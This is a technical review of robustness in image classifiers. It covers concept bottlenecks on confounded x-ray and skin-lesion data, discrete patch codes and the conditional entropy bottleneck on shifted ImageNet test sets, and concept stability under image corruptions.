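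Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten two-class datasets, five of x-rays and five of skin lesions. In the training data, each class came entirely from a different group of patients or images, and the test data reversed the pairing. In one dataset, for instance, all the training images of one lung condition came from male patients and all those of the other from female patients, and the sexes were swapped in the test data. The x-ray groups differed in sex, age, race, body position or source dataset. The skin lesion groups differed in sex, age, skin colour, location on the body or hospital.

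This is the strongest possible correlation shift, because group membership predicts every training label correctly and every test label incorrectly. As in Deng and Jia's second counterexample, a model can't learn from the training labels which feature is stable, so that information has to come from the encoder, the concepts or the sign prior.

### How much comes from the bottleneck

Yang and colleagues compared KnoBo with several models with encoders trained on the same medical images. The fine-tuned transformer adjusts its whole encoder to the task, while the linear probe keeps the encoder frozen. Language-shaped learning (LSL) trains the encoder on KnoBo's concept labels, then classifies from the encoder's features without a bottleneck. PCBM-h uses KnoBo's concepts but adds an unrestricted path from the image features to the label. LaBo is a concept bottleneck that uses the confounded training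 data to help select its concepts.

The table shows average accuracy. The random-split columns come from ten other datasets with no planted shortcut.

| Model | X-rays, training pattern | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, random split | Skin, training pattern | Skin, reversed | Skin, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
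| LSL | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| PCBM-h | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| KnoBo without sign prior | 91.6% | 48.1% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 69.1% | 78.4% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

When the shortcut was reversed at test time, KnoBo beat the fine-tuned transformer by 41.8 percentage points on x-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions (the paper prints these differences with percent signs). KnoBo lost 7.0 and 9.6 points, respectively, on data that followed the training pattern. Yang and colleagues selected models using only such data, so knowledge of the reversal didn't influence the results.

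The fine-tuned transformer is a weak baseline under the reversal. Part of KnoBo's advantage over it comes from not fine-tuning the encoder on the confounded images, and the linear probe doesn't fine-tune it either. On x-rays, freezing the encoder accounts for 13.7 points of the 41.8-point advantage, replacing the encoder's features with concept scores accounts for 17.4, and the sign prior accounts for 10.7. On skin lesions, the same steps account for 4.5, 17.0 and 1.4 points.

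The middle step combines the bottleneck with extra training labels for the concepts. LSL, which uses the same labels without the bottleneck, reached 55.1% on the reversed x-rays, compared with 48.1% for KnoBo without its sign prior. So the extra labels can explain the gain on x-rays without a bottleneck. On skin lesions, KnoBo without the sign prior was 10 points ahead of LSL. The comparison isn't exact, because LSL retrains the encoder on the concept labels and KnoBo leaves it frozen.

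The averages hide a pattern in the separate datasets. Accuracy on the reversed tests was as follows.

| Planted shortcut | Linear probe | LSL | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: sex | 46.7% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| X-rays: age | 11.4% | 53.8% | 38.8% |
| X-rays: body position | 17.0% | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| X-rays: race | 71.4% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| X-rays: source dataset | 6.8% | 31.8% | 52.3% |
| Skin: sex | 69.7% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
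| Skin: age | 60.7% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: location on the body | 37.2% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Skin: skin colour | 65.8% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Skin: hospital | 27.1% | 27.9% | 77.5% |

KnoBo leads LSL by far the most on the two datasets in which the shortcut was the source of the images. Without those two, KnoBo averages half a point less than LSL on x-rays and 3.6 points more on skin lesions. A bottleneck may be most useful against this type of shortcut because image sources tend to differ in features such as contrast and framing, which don't correspond to any medical concept. Age is more closely tied to medical concepts, since many findings become more common with age. On the x-rays confounded by age, KnoBo scored 38.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its concept scores must still have carried information about age.

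The PCBM-h results are the best evidence that restricting a model to its concepts matters. PCBM-h had KnoBo's concepts but could also use other image features, and its accuracy was almost identical to the linear probe's. LaBo could use only its concepts but gained little, which suggests that a bottleneck also needs concepts chosen independently of the confounded data. Neither comparison isolates one cause, because both models lack KnoBo's sign prior and trained concept classifiers.

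Limiting the number of features doesn't explain the gain. Yang and colleagues compared bottlenecks with linear probes given the same number of the encoder's features, from 15 to 135, and the bottlenecks did better at every size. Replacing KnoBo's trained classifiers with scores from directly comparing an image with the text of a concept lowered accuracy on the reversed tests to 51.5% for x-rays and 69.4% for skin lesions.

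Drawing concepts from medical texts improved accuracy little or not at all. When GPT-4 wrote the concepts without reading any documents, accuracy averaged over data with the training shortcut and data with the shortcut reversed was 72.9% on x-rays and 78.4% on skin lesions. Concepts from medical articles scored 74.3% and 78.3%, and concepts from medical textbooks did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone on both image types. GPT-4 had presumably learned most of the relevant medicine during training.

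KnoBo's average accuracy on the confounded x-rays fell only from 74.3% to 72.5% with 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000, although the encoder had still trained on the full collection of images and reports.

Some of the concepts may be hard to see in an image. Two medical students rated a sample of the x-ray concepts drawn from articles at 3.70 out of 4 for relevance to diagnosis, but 2.77 for whether a person could verify them from the image. A classifier for a concept that is hard to see may instead learn something that occurs with it in the reports, as the tail colour predictor learned to use the bird's body.

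### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

With planted shortcuts, the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but the size of the gain depends on how complete the reversal is. Suppose a fraction $q$ of new patients breaks the training pattern. On x-rays, the fine-tuned transformer's expected accuracy is $96.7(1-q) + 17.0q$ and KnoBo's is $89.7(1-q) + 58.8q$, so KnoBo is more accurate when $q$ exceeds about 14%. On skin lesions, the threshold is about 30%. These thresholds apply to models trained on data with no exceptions to the pattern. Natural training data usually contain some exceptions, such as a few waterbirds on land, and a standard network can learn from them.

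In the random-split datasets, any natural shortcut also holds in the test images, so a model that ignores it loses accuracy. On skin lesions, KnoBo was 6.2 points less accurate than the fine-tuned transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute its weaker results there to the small set of machine-captioned images used to train the concept classifiers. The transformer may also have used shortcuts that KnoBo did not. A random split can't separate these two explanations, but a test on images from new hospitals could if the shortcuts differ between hospitals.

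A planted shortcut is also easy to leave out of the list of concepts, because the experimenter knows what it is. Patient sex and the name of the hospital are not among the visible signs of disease that KnoBo looks for. A natural shortcut, however, can be a legitimate medical concept. For example, a chest tube on an x-ray often means that doctors have already treated a collapsed lung. The tube can be seen on the image and is often mentioned in reports, and a language model would probably classify it as evidence for the diagnosis. A bottleneck that includes this concept could score well on treated patients and miss the untreated ones, who most need the diagnosis.

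## Discrete tokens and information bottlenecks on image benchmarks

ImageNet contains unintended shortcuts, such as fur texture, which identifies many animals in photographs but is missing from line drawings. Researchers can't list every such cue, so they have built test sets that each change the images in a different way. A constraint that raises accuracy on some of these sets and lowers it on others has probably changed which features the model uses, while one that raises accuracy on all of them may simply have produced a better model.

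### What each test set changes

| Test set | What changes | What helps a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected like the originals | The same features as before |
| ImageNet-Rendition | Paintings, cartoons and other artwork | Shape, since colour and texture vary |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Shape, since colour is gone and little texture remains |
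| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs repainted in the style of a painting | Shape, since texture is misleading |
| ObjectNet | Unusual backgrounds, contexts and viewpoints | Recognizing an object without its usual setting |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that fooled a ResNet50 | Fine detail, since many objects are small, and ignoring misleading textures |
| ImageNet-C | Fifteen corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths | Features that survive damage to the image |

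The usual score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an early CNN:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15} \sum_{c} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}},$$

where $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$. Lower is better, and a score of 60 means about 60% as many errors as AlexNet.

### Replacing pixels with codes

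A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and normally computes a vector from each patch's pixels. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gave the transformer a code for each patch from a codebook of 1,024 vectors. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches, and each code carries 10 bits, so the transformer receives 1,960 bits, compared with about 1.2 million for the original pixels.

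An encoder, a codebook and a decoder first learn to reconstruct ImageNet photographs without labels. A transformer then learns to classify images from the codes while the encoder stays frozen. This classification training can change the code vectors but not which patches share a code, so the labels don't affect what the rounding discards.

Mao and colleagues tested transformers that received only the codes and transformers that also received 32 numbers per patch computed from the raw pixels. The codes-only transformers give better evidence about features, because the others can also use pixel information that the codes leave out. Every column of the table except the last gives accuracy.

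| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Rendition | Sketch | Stylized | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, pixels | 75.2% | 63.0% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 24.5% | 10.4% | 62.0 |
| ViT-S, codes | 72.4% | 60.9% | 42.6% | 31.2% | 18.4% | 24.0% | 7.5% | 66.8 |
| ViT-S, both | 77.0% | 64.5% | 39.0% | 28.8% | 14.2% | 26.5% | 11.9% | 56.9 |
| ViT-B, pixels | 78.7% | 67.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 10.4% | 28.7% | 16.9% | 53.5 |
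| ViT-B, codes | 78.7% | 66.5% | 48.8% | 39.1% | 22.2% | 30.3% | 14.8% | 55.2 |
| ViT-B, both | 79.5% | 68.1% | 44.8% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 17.2% | 46.2 |

With codes alone, the small transformer (ViT-S) gained about 8 points on each of the three sets that reward shape. It lost 2 to 3 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, and its corruption error rose. A model that was simply better would have improved on ordinary photographs too, so the most likely explanation is a move from texture to shape. (The score 10.39% appears three times among the pixel models, which may be a copying error, but the larger ViT-B shows the same pattern.)

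ObjectNet accuracy barely changed for ViT-S and rose by less than 2 points for ViT-B. The codes seem to have reduced reliance on texture much more than reliance on the usual background or viewpoint.

Images decoded from the codes show a similar loss. They usually keep an object's outline but replace its fine texture with a different one, and they often lose small objects altogether. In one example, a group of small whales disappeared. ImageNet-A contains many small objects, so losing them may explain the lower accuracy there.

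Mao and colleagues made six such comparisons between codes and pixels, across different model sizes, architectures and training data. Accuracy on the shape sets (Rendition, Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet) rose in all six. Corruption error fell in four and rose in two, and ImageNet-A accuracy fell in four.

Stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) helped more on Sketch than discrete codes did. It raised the pixel-based ViT-B from 14.3% to 28.6%, while codes without the stronger augmentation reached 23.7%.

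### Adding some pixels back

The combined models beat the pixel models on every test in the table, which makes them more useful but harder to interpret. They also lose some of the codes' advantage on sketches. Mao and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the number of pixel-based values per patch in ViT-B.

| Pixel-based values per patch | ImageNet | Sketch | Stylized | ImageNet-A | Corruption error |
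|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (codes only) | 78.7% | 39.1% | 22.2% | 14.8% | 55.2 |
| 8 | 79.1% | 34.7% | 21.2% | 15.2% | 48.4 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 46.2 |
| 128 | 80.0% | 31.7% | 15.5% | 17.8% | 49.6 |
| Pixels only | 78.7% | 28.6% | 10.4% | 16.9% | 53.5 |

More pixel information generally reduced accuracy on sketches and stylized images and raised it on ImageNet-A. A mixture of codes and pixel information gave the lowest corruption error. Perhaps the transformer can rely on the codes when noise distorts the pixel values, and on the pixel values when noise changes the codes, but Mao and colleagues didn't test this. They chose 32 values because that gave the best balance on these same test sets, so the combined results are slightly inflated.

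They also describe the improvement as consistent across all the benchmarks, but their results include exceptions. When they pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a dataset about 11 times larger than ImageNet, the combined model scored 45.0% on ImageNet-A and the pixel model scored 46.6%. For MLP-Mixer, a related architecture trained on ImageNet, the scores were 4.8% and 5.2%.

Another test supports the view that discrete codes make models rely more on shape. Mao and colleagues trained models without position embeddings, the vectors added to patch vectors to encode each patch's location, so the transformer received an unordered set of patches. The pixel-based ViT-B still reached 76.5% on ImageNet, but the combined model fell to 56.3% and the codes-only model to 16.3%. A single patch of pixels is often enough to identify a class, but a single code is not. A transformer that receives codes therefore has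 to use their arrangement, which includes the layout of the background as well as the shape of the object.

On images with conflicting shape and texture cues, shape bias rose from 0.42 for the pixel-based ViT-B to 0.62 for the combined model, compared with 0.96 for people. Kim and colleagues pointed out that this ratio can rise even when a model identifies few shapes. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet also nearly doubled, but only to 19.4%.

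### How much depends on the quantizer

The models with codes also include the quantizer's encoder, a separately trained network with 23.7 million parameters, more than the 22.2 million in ViT-S. This extra capacity or training might explain the results even if rounding has no effect.

Capacity alone doesn't explain the gain on shape. The codes-only model still scored 35.0% on Sketch and 45.9% on Rendition when its encoder added only 3.0 million parameters to ViT-B's 86 million, but its ImageNet-A accuracy fell to 10.7% and its corruption error rose to 58.6. A larger encoder therefore mainly reduces the losses from using codes, though it also adds about 4 points on Sketch.

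To test whether the codes had to be discrete, Mao and colleagues replaced them with continuous features from a CNN with the same architecture as the quantizer's encoder. Sketch accuracy was then about 25%, below the plain ViT-B's 28.6%. They conclude that discreteness is necessary, but they don't say whether the CNN had the same pretraining as the encoder. A cleaner control would keep the pretrained encoder unchanged and remove only the rounding.

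The quantizer's training data also mattered. All the transformers in the next table trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Input to ViT-B | ImageNet | Rendition | Sketch | ImageNet-A | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 84.2% | 51.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 49.6 |
| Codes, quantizer trained on ImageNet | 83.3% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 33.5% | 55.3 |
| Codes, quantizer trained on ImageNet-21K | 83.4% | 55.3% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 45.9 |

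Codes from the quantizer trained on fewer images hardly improved Rendition accuracy and made corruption error worse, while codes from the quantizer trained on more images improved both. Both quantizers round, so rounding can't explain the difference. In the main experiments, however, the quantizer and the transformer were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so extra images can't explain the gain there.

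The type of quantizer made less difference. The main quantizer was trained with extra losses that reward realistic reconstructions. With a simpler quantizer trained without these losses, the model scored 35.2% on Sketch and 23.4% on Stylized-ImageNet, and its corruption error of 52.2 was slightly better than the pixel model's. Changing the codebook size from 1,024 to 8,192 had little effect.

### Pulling each class towards its centre

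The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), in contrast, uses the labels to determine what to discard. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, applied it to standard CNNs. During training, the network adds random noise $\epsilon$ to its final representation $f(x)$ and learns a centre $\mu_y$ for each class. With noise of variance 1, the loss for each image becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[-\log q(y \mid f(x)+\epsilon)\big] + \frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\,\lVert f(x)-\mu_y \rVert^2 .$$

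The first term rewards correct classification despite the noise, which pushes the classes apart. The second pulls each image towards the centre of its class. A lower $\rho$ means stronger compression, because the factor $e^{-\rho}$ falls from 1 at $\rho=0$ to about 0.14 at $\rho=2$ and 0.0025 at $\rho=6$. The network adds no noise at test time. As the counterexamples to entropy penalties suggest, this loss does not directly discourage the network from using a shortcut that identifies the class well.

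Fischer and Alemi first tested their models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A strongly compressed model ($\rho=0$) had a corruption error of 52.0, compared with 61.2 for a weakly compressed one ($\rho=5$). This is weak evidence that compression helps, because they didn't run the test on a standard network. They also write that their CIFAR-10 models with $\rho$ below 1 collapsed to chance, which is hard to reconcile with the result at $\rho=0$.

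Their ImageNet experiments were much larger, with 86 networks. For each architecture, they chose the $\rho$ that gave the best accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The table lists the standard network's error rate first and the CEB network's second. The corruption column is a plain average, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

| Network | ImageNet | Corruptions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no augmentation | 24.0% → 22.8% | 60.9% → 56.9% | 96.8% → 94.9% |
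| ResNet152, no augmentation | 22.4% → 21.6% | 56.8% → 51.9% | 93.4% → 91.5% |
| ResNet50 | 22.5% → 21.9% | 50.8% → 49.0% | 94.2% → 92.0% |
| ResNet50, double width | 21.8% → 20.2% | 48.9% → 45.5% | 89.8% → 88.1% |
| ResNet152 | 20.7% → 19.9% | 45.2% → 43.3% | 87.1% → 86.5% |
| ResNet152, double width | 20.7% → 19.3% | 45.5% → 41.8% | 84.6% → 82.0% |

CEB reduced the error in 89 of the 90 combinations of network and corruption type. On ImageNet-A the gains were small, and even the best network misclassified about four images in five.

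CEB also improved accuracy on ordinary images, so some of its gain on corrupted images would be expected anyway. Among the four standard networks trained with augmentation, each additional point of ImageNet error corresponds to about three additional points of corruption error. The four corresponding CEB networks have about the corruption error that this trend predicts from their ImageNet error, or up to 1.7 points more. The two CEB networks trained without augmentation have 0.9 and 2.9 points less corruption error than the trend between their standard counterparts predicts. These trends are based on very few networks.

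Fischer and Alemi made a better-matched comparison. For each architecture, they chose the CEB network whose ImageNet accuracy was closest to the standard network's. The CEB networks were still more accurate on average at every corruption strength. This suggests that CEB improves robustness to corruption beyond what better general accuracy would explain, but the results appear only in a graph, and the CEB networks were also slightly more accurate on ordinary images.

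### Noise or compression?

CEB adds noise as well as a penalty, and the noise may account for much of its effect. Lee, Arnab and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Compressive Visual Representations*, using networks that learn from unlabelled images. These networks learn to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph, such as different crops. CEB then penalizes information about one copy that the other doesn't share, so the choice of alterations determines what the network should discard. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) similarly analyses an entropy penalty that can align images from different sources without needing source labels.

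Lee and colleagues tested the representations with linear probes. SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 32.9% without CEB, 35.8% with noise but no compression penalty, and 36.7% with the best penalty. Noise alone gave about three quarters of the gain.

On Rendition, the same three models scored 17.8%, 17.6% and 18.2%, so CEB's effect was far smaller than the gains of about 8 and 11 points that discrete codes gave ViT-S and ViT-B. With longer training, CEB improved accuracy on all seven shifted test sets for both SimCLR and BYOL. BYOL gained 0.7 to 2.9 points on these sets and 1.4 points on ImageNet itself. Because the gains are small and appear almost everywhere, they seem to reflect a better model overall more than a change in its features.

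### Why the results on attacks didn't hold up

Fischer and Alemi also reported that CEB improved resistance to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a mistake. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient of the network's loss for several steps to find a harmful change. On CIFAR-10, CEB models scored over 80% under one such attack, compared with 66% for a standard network. Under another, many of them beat a network trained specifically to resist it. On ImageNet, CEB raised the double-width ResNet152's accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 20.7%.

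A network can score well on this test without being robust. If its loss is nearly flat or very uneven around an image, an attack that follows the gradient may miss a harmful change. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

In 2021, Korshunova, Alemi and colleagues found several signs of gradient obfuscation in variational information bottleneck (VIB) models. In one test on handwritten digits, they allowed an attack to change each image enough to turn it solid grey, which should reduce a ten-class classifier to 10% accuracy. Some VIB models scored higher, so the attack was missing harmful changes. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with more random starting points reduced the accuracy of VIB models to zero.

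In the usual PGD test on CIFAR-10, some standard networks with no defence outscored a network trained to resist attacks, which showed that the test was unreliable. Under a stronger set of attacks, the standard networks scored zero and the best CEB model scored only 15.8%.

Fischer and Alemi's own ImageNet results also depended on the attack. The published version used a ten-step attack that limits the change to each pixel, and a CEB ResNet50 without augmentation scored 9.0%. The preprint used twenty steps, and the corresponding model scored 0.6%. The double-width ResNet152 scored about 20% in both versions. Korshunova and colleagues didn't test ImageNet models, so whether the larger networks resist stronger attacks remains open.

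None of this affects the results on corruptions or ImageNet-A, because those images are the same for every network and are made without using the network's gradients. CEB's gains there still stand, though it remains unclear how much of them comes from noise and how much from better overall accuracy.

### Modern pretrained encoders

The ImageNet classifiers above were trained only on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K, and broader pretraining has since raised the baseline. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that CLIP with a ViT-B-sized transformer scores 72.7% on Rendition, 44.9% on Sketch and 49.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 48.8%, 39.1% and 14.8% for the codes-only ViT-B.

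Corruptions remain a problem for such encoders. *Mint* (2025) found that as corruptions become more severe, CLIP's representations of different images become more alike, whether or not the images share a class. Fine-tuning can also reduce CLIP's useful bias towards shape, according to earlier work reviewed in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). A bottleneck might help with either problem, but no test from 2025 or 2026 appears to add discrete codes or CEB to a modern pretrained image encoder and measure accuracy on these style, sketch and corruption sets.

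Research on discrete image tokens has mostly measured properties other than out-of-distribution generalization. *Mitigating Premature Discretization with Progressive Quantization for Robust Vector Tokenization* (2026) evaluates how well tokens reconstruct and generate images. In *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025), robustness means that the decoder can still produce a good image when some tokens are wrong.

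The closest recent test of discrete tokens uses adversarial attacks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked UniTok, a discrete tokenizer trained partly on image captions. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.3% to zero when the attack could change each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255. Rounding the encoder's output to a discrete code did not protect against the attack, because an attack can push the output across the boundary between two codes.

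Training the encoder further to keep its outputs stable under attack raised accuracy to 31.9%, with almost no loss on unaltered images. The codebook stayed fixed, so the improvement came from the encoder. Random noise is a much milder test than an attack, and these results don't show how the tokens would perform on ImageNet-C.

In *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025) trained two types of information bottleneck classifier, VIB and CEB, on top of a frozen InceptionV3, an older CNN. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly fell, while resistance to two adversarial attacks rose. They didn't use PGD or the stronger attacks that had shown the earlier models to be vulnerable, and they didn't test on shifted datasets.

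*Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds an information bottleneck to language models that also accept images, about three quarters of the way through the layers. It reports consistently better robustness across 30 shifts, including changes in brightness, typing errors and unusual examples. However, later layers receive the average of the compressed and original representations, so information can still bypass the bottleneck. Also, the shifts it describes damage the input or make it less typical, but don't reverse a correlation that the model learned in training.

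## Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks on corrupted and perturbed inputs

Noise, blur and typing errors can cause errors even in a classifier that relies only on stable features, because the damage can hide those features or distort how the network encodes them. Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks also explain each prediction, using concept scores or the closest prototypes. If damage to an image changes those scores or prototypes, the explanation shows the wrong evidence.

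### Three concept bottlenecks on one encoder

Many recent CBMs attach a concept layer to a large, frozen pretrained encoder. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. All three used the same CLIP encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. The models differ in where their concepts come from.

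- **Label-free CBM** starts from written concept names, 4,589 for ImageNet and 329 for the birds, and uses CLIP's text encoder to connect them to images.
- **Post-hoc CBM** uses the same 4,589 names for ImageNet. For the birds, it learns 112 concepts from attributes that people labelled.
- **DCBM** cuts training images into segments, clusters the segments' embeddings and uses one real crop from each cluster as a concept. It has 2,048 concepts for ImageNet and 1,024 for the birds.

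In each model, a linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores. Zhang and colleagues trained everything on clean images, then tested with ten corruptions at five strengths. Motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog came from ImageNet-C. The other six imitate camera problems such as dead pixels, missing scan lines or a large covered patch. They ran each test image through the model once clean and once corrupted.

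The table shows averages over the ten corruptions at the highest strength.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Images whose top concept changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, label-free CBM | 75% | 35% | 83% |
| ImageNet, post-hoc CBM | 72% | 32% | 82% |
| ImageNet, DCBM | 70% | 27% | 91% |
| Birds, label-free CBM | 75% | 23% | 94% |
| Birds, post-hoc CBM | 78% | 29% | 89% |
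| Birds, DCBM | 76% | 16% | 100% |

Gaussian noise did the most damage in every case and left the three models with 5 to 9% accuracy on ImageNet. The explanations changed well beyond the top concept. On ImageNet, an average of fewer than two of an image's five highest-ranked concepts stayed in the top five.

The embeddings changed less. Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between an image's clean and corrupted embeddings averaged 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.73 on the birds. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

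### How a small change reorders the concepts

The linear layer receives standardized concept activations,

$$\tilde a_k = \frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of concept $k$ for the current image, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation over clean images. A standardized value of 2 means that the activation is two standard deviations above its usual level.

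DCBM first passes its scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1. With 2,048 concepts, the average activation is about 0.0005. When Zhang and colleagues dropped random pixels from a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, the activation of its top concept fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. This activation has a standard deviation of only 0.00003 over clean images, so its standardized value fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The concept then contributed much less to the correct class, and the model predicted an American egret, another white bird.

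The prediction changed because the missing pixels moved the concept's activation by nearly three times its usual variation between images. The activations are tiny, but dividing by $\sigma_k$ only changes their units, and a linear layer without that step could compute the same thing with much larger weights. The text-based models have no softmax, yet their top concept also changed in more than 80% of ImageNet images.

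The softmax makes the problem harder to detect. Even at the highest corruption strength, DCBM's activations summed to 1, and the overall size of the activation vector changed by less than 0.1%. A monitor that checks only such totals would miss the reordering, so Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the concepts' ranks.

A new top concept doesn't always lead to a wrong prediction. Motion blur also reordered the concepts for the cockatoo, but the model still classified it correctly. The mildest patch masking, which covered 2% of each ImageNet image, changed the label-free CBM's top concept in 48% of images but reduced accuracy only from 75.5% to 72%. Some of these changes may be harmless, since several of the 4,589 concepts could describe nearly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues measured how stable the explanations were but didn't test whether people would find the new ones misleading.

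### A linear probe on the same embeddings

A cosine similarity of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, although Zhang and colleagues describe the direction of the embedding as largely preserved. A linear probe gives a better idea of how much usable information is left, because it predicts the class directly from the embedding. The next table compares the probe with the three CBMs and with zero-shot CLIP, which selects the class whose name best matches the image and needs no training on the dataset. The results for corrupted images are averages at the middle corruption strength.

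| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 55.4% | 41.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

The linear probe beat every CBM on both clean and corrupted images, but it still lost 23 points on ImageNet, even though the average cosine similarity at this strength was about 0.80. The probe has no concept layer, so all of that loss comes from the embedding.

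On ImageNet, the bottleneck seems to make the classifier somewhat less accurate but not much more sensitive to corruption. The label-free CBM trailed the probe by 4.2 points on clean images and 3.5 on corrupted ones. On the bird images, corruption widened the gap for all three models, from 3.7 to 8.3 points for the post-hoc CBM, from 6.3 to 19.4 for the label-free CBM and from 5.6 to 24.0 for DCBM.

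On the birds, DCBM had the most concepts and lost the most accuracy, while the post-hoc CBM had the fewest and lost the least. However, the number of concepts doesn't explain these differences. Labelled attributes may have given the post-hoc CBM more reliable concepts, but the three models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

The text-based CBMs are also linear classifiers of the embedding. If $z$ is the embedding, $C$ the matrix of concept vectors and $W$ the weights of the last layer, their output is

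$$W C z + b,$$

with the standardization absorbed into $W$ and $b$. With 4,589 concepts for a 512-number embedding, the concept layer on ImageNet need not discard anything. Most of the constraint comes from a penalty that sets about 99% of the weights in $W$ to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts. The experiment therefore tests sparse, named combinations of CLIP's features more than it tests a limit on information.

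The concept bottlenecks that did well on TravelingBirds were compared with a standard network trained on the planted backgrounds. A fair test of a modern concept bottleneck model under correlation shift would also compare it with a linear probe on its frozen encoder.

### Keeping only the stable concepts

Some concepts change more than others when an image is damaged. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a score for each concept,

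$$d_k = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\,f,\,s}\, \big| u_k(x_{f,s}) - u_k(x) \big|,$$

where $u_k(x)$ is the score of concept $k$ for the clean image $x$, before any softmax, and $x_{f,s}$ is the same image with corruption $f$ at strength $s$. So $d_k$ is the average distance that concept $k$ moves over all images, corruptions and strengths. Most concepts moved little, while a minority moved two or three times as far.

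They removed the concepts with the highest $d_k$ and retrained the last layer on clean images. For the post-hoc CBM on the birds, they divided $d_k$ by the concept's usual variation, because its concept scores don't share a scale. The table shows accuracy on corrupted images. For the last column, they ranked the concepts without using the corruption the model was tested on.

| Dataset and model | Concepts kept | All concepts | Stable concepts | Stable concepts, new corruption |
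|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, label-free CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, post-hoc CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | 50.4% | 50.1% |
| ImageNet, DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| Birds, label-free CBM | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | 42.8% | 41.5% |
| Birds, post-hoc CBM | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 51.8% |
| Birds, DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | 44.6% | 44.1% |

Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the birds, but only by 0.7 to 1.3 on ImageNet. Random subsets of the same size always did worse than the full set, so having fewer concepts doesn't explain the improvement. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc CBM on the birds, where the loss of 1.6 points nearly cancelled the gain. The linear probe was still more accurate than every pruned model.

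For DCBM, part of the gain comes from image resolution. Many of its fragile concepts came from small, thin crops that CLIP had to enlarge. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the crops that produced stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side, the median $d_k$ rose from 0.044 to 0.106. With 200 concepts kept on ImageNet, the selected set beat a random one by 4.7 points, and selecting by crop size alone accounted for 2.5 of those points.

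Pruning DCBM's 2,048 concepts to the 200 most stable also gave 12.9 points higher accuracy on corrupted images than building 200 concepts from scratch by clustering.

A stable concept can still be a shortcut. Open water, for example, is often recognizable when blurred, so a concept for it might have a low $d_k$. Zhang and colleagues tested only corruptions, so their results don't show which stable concepts describe the object.

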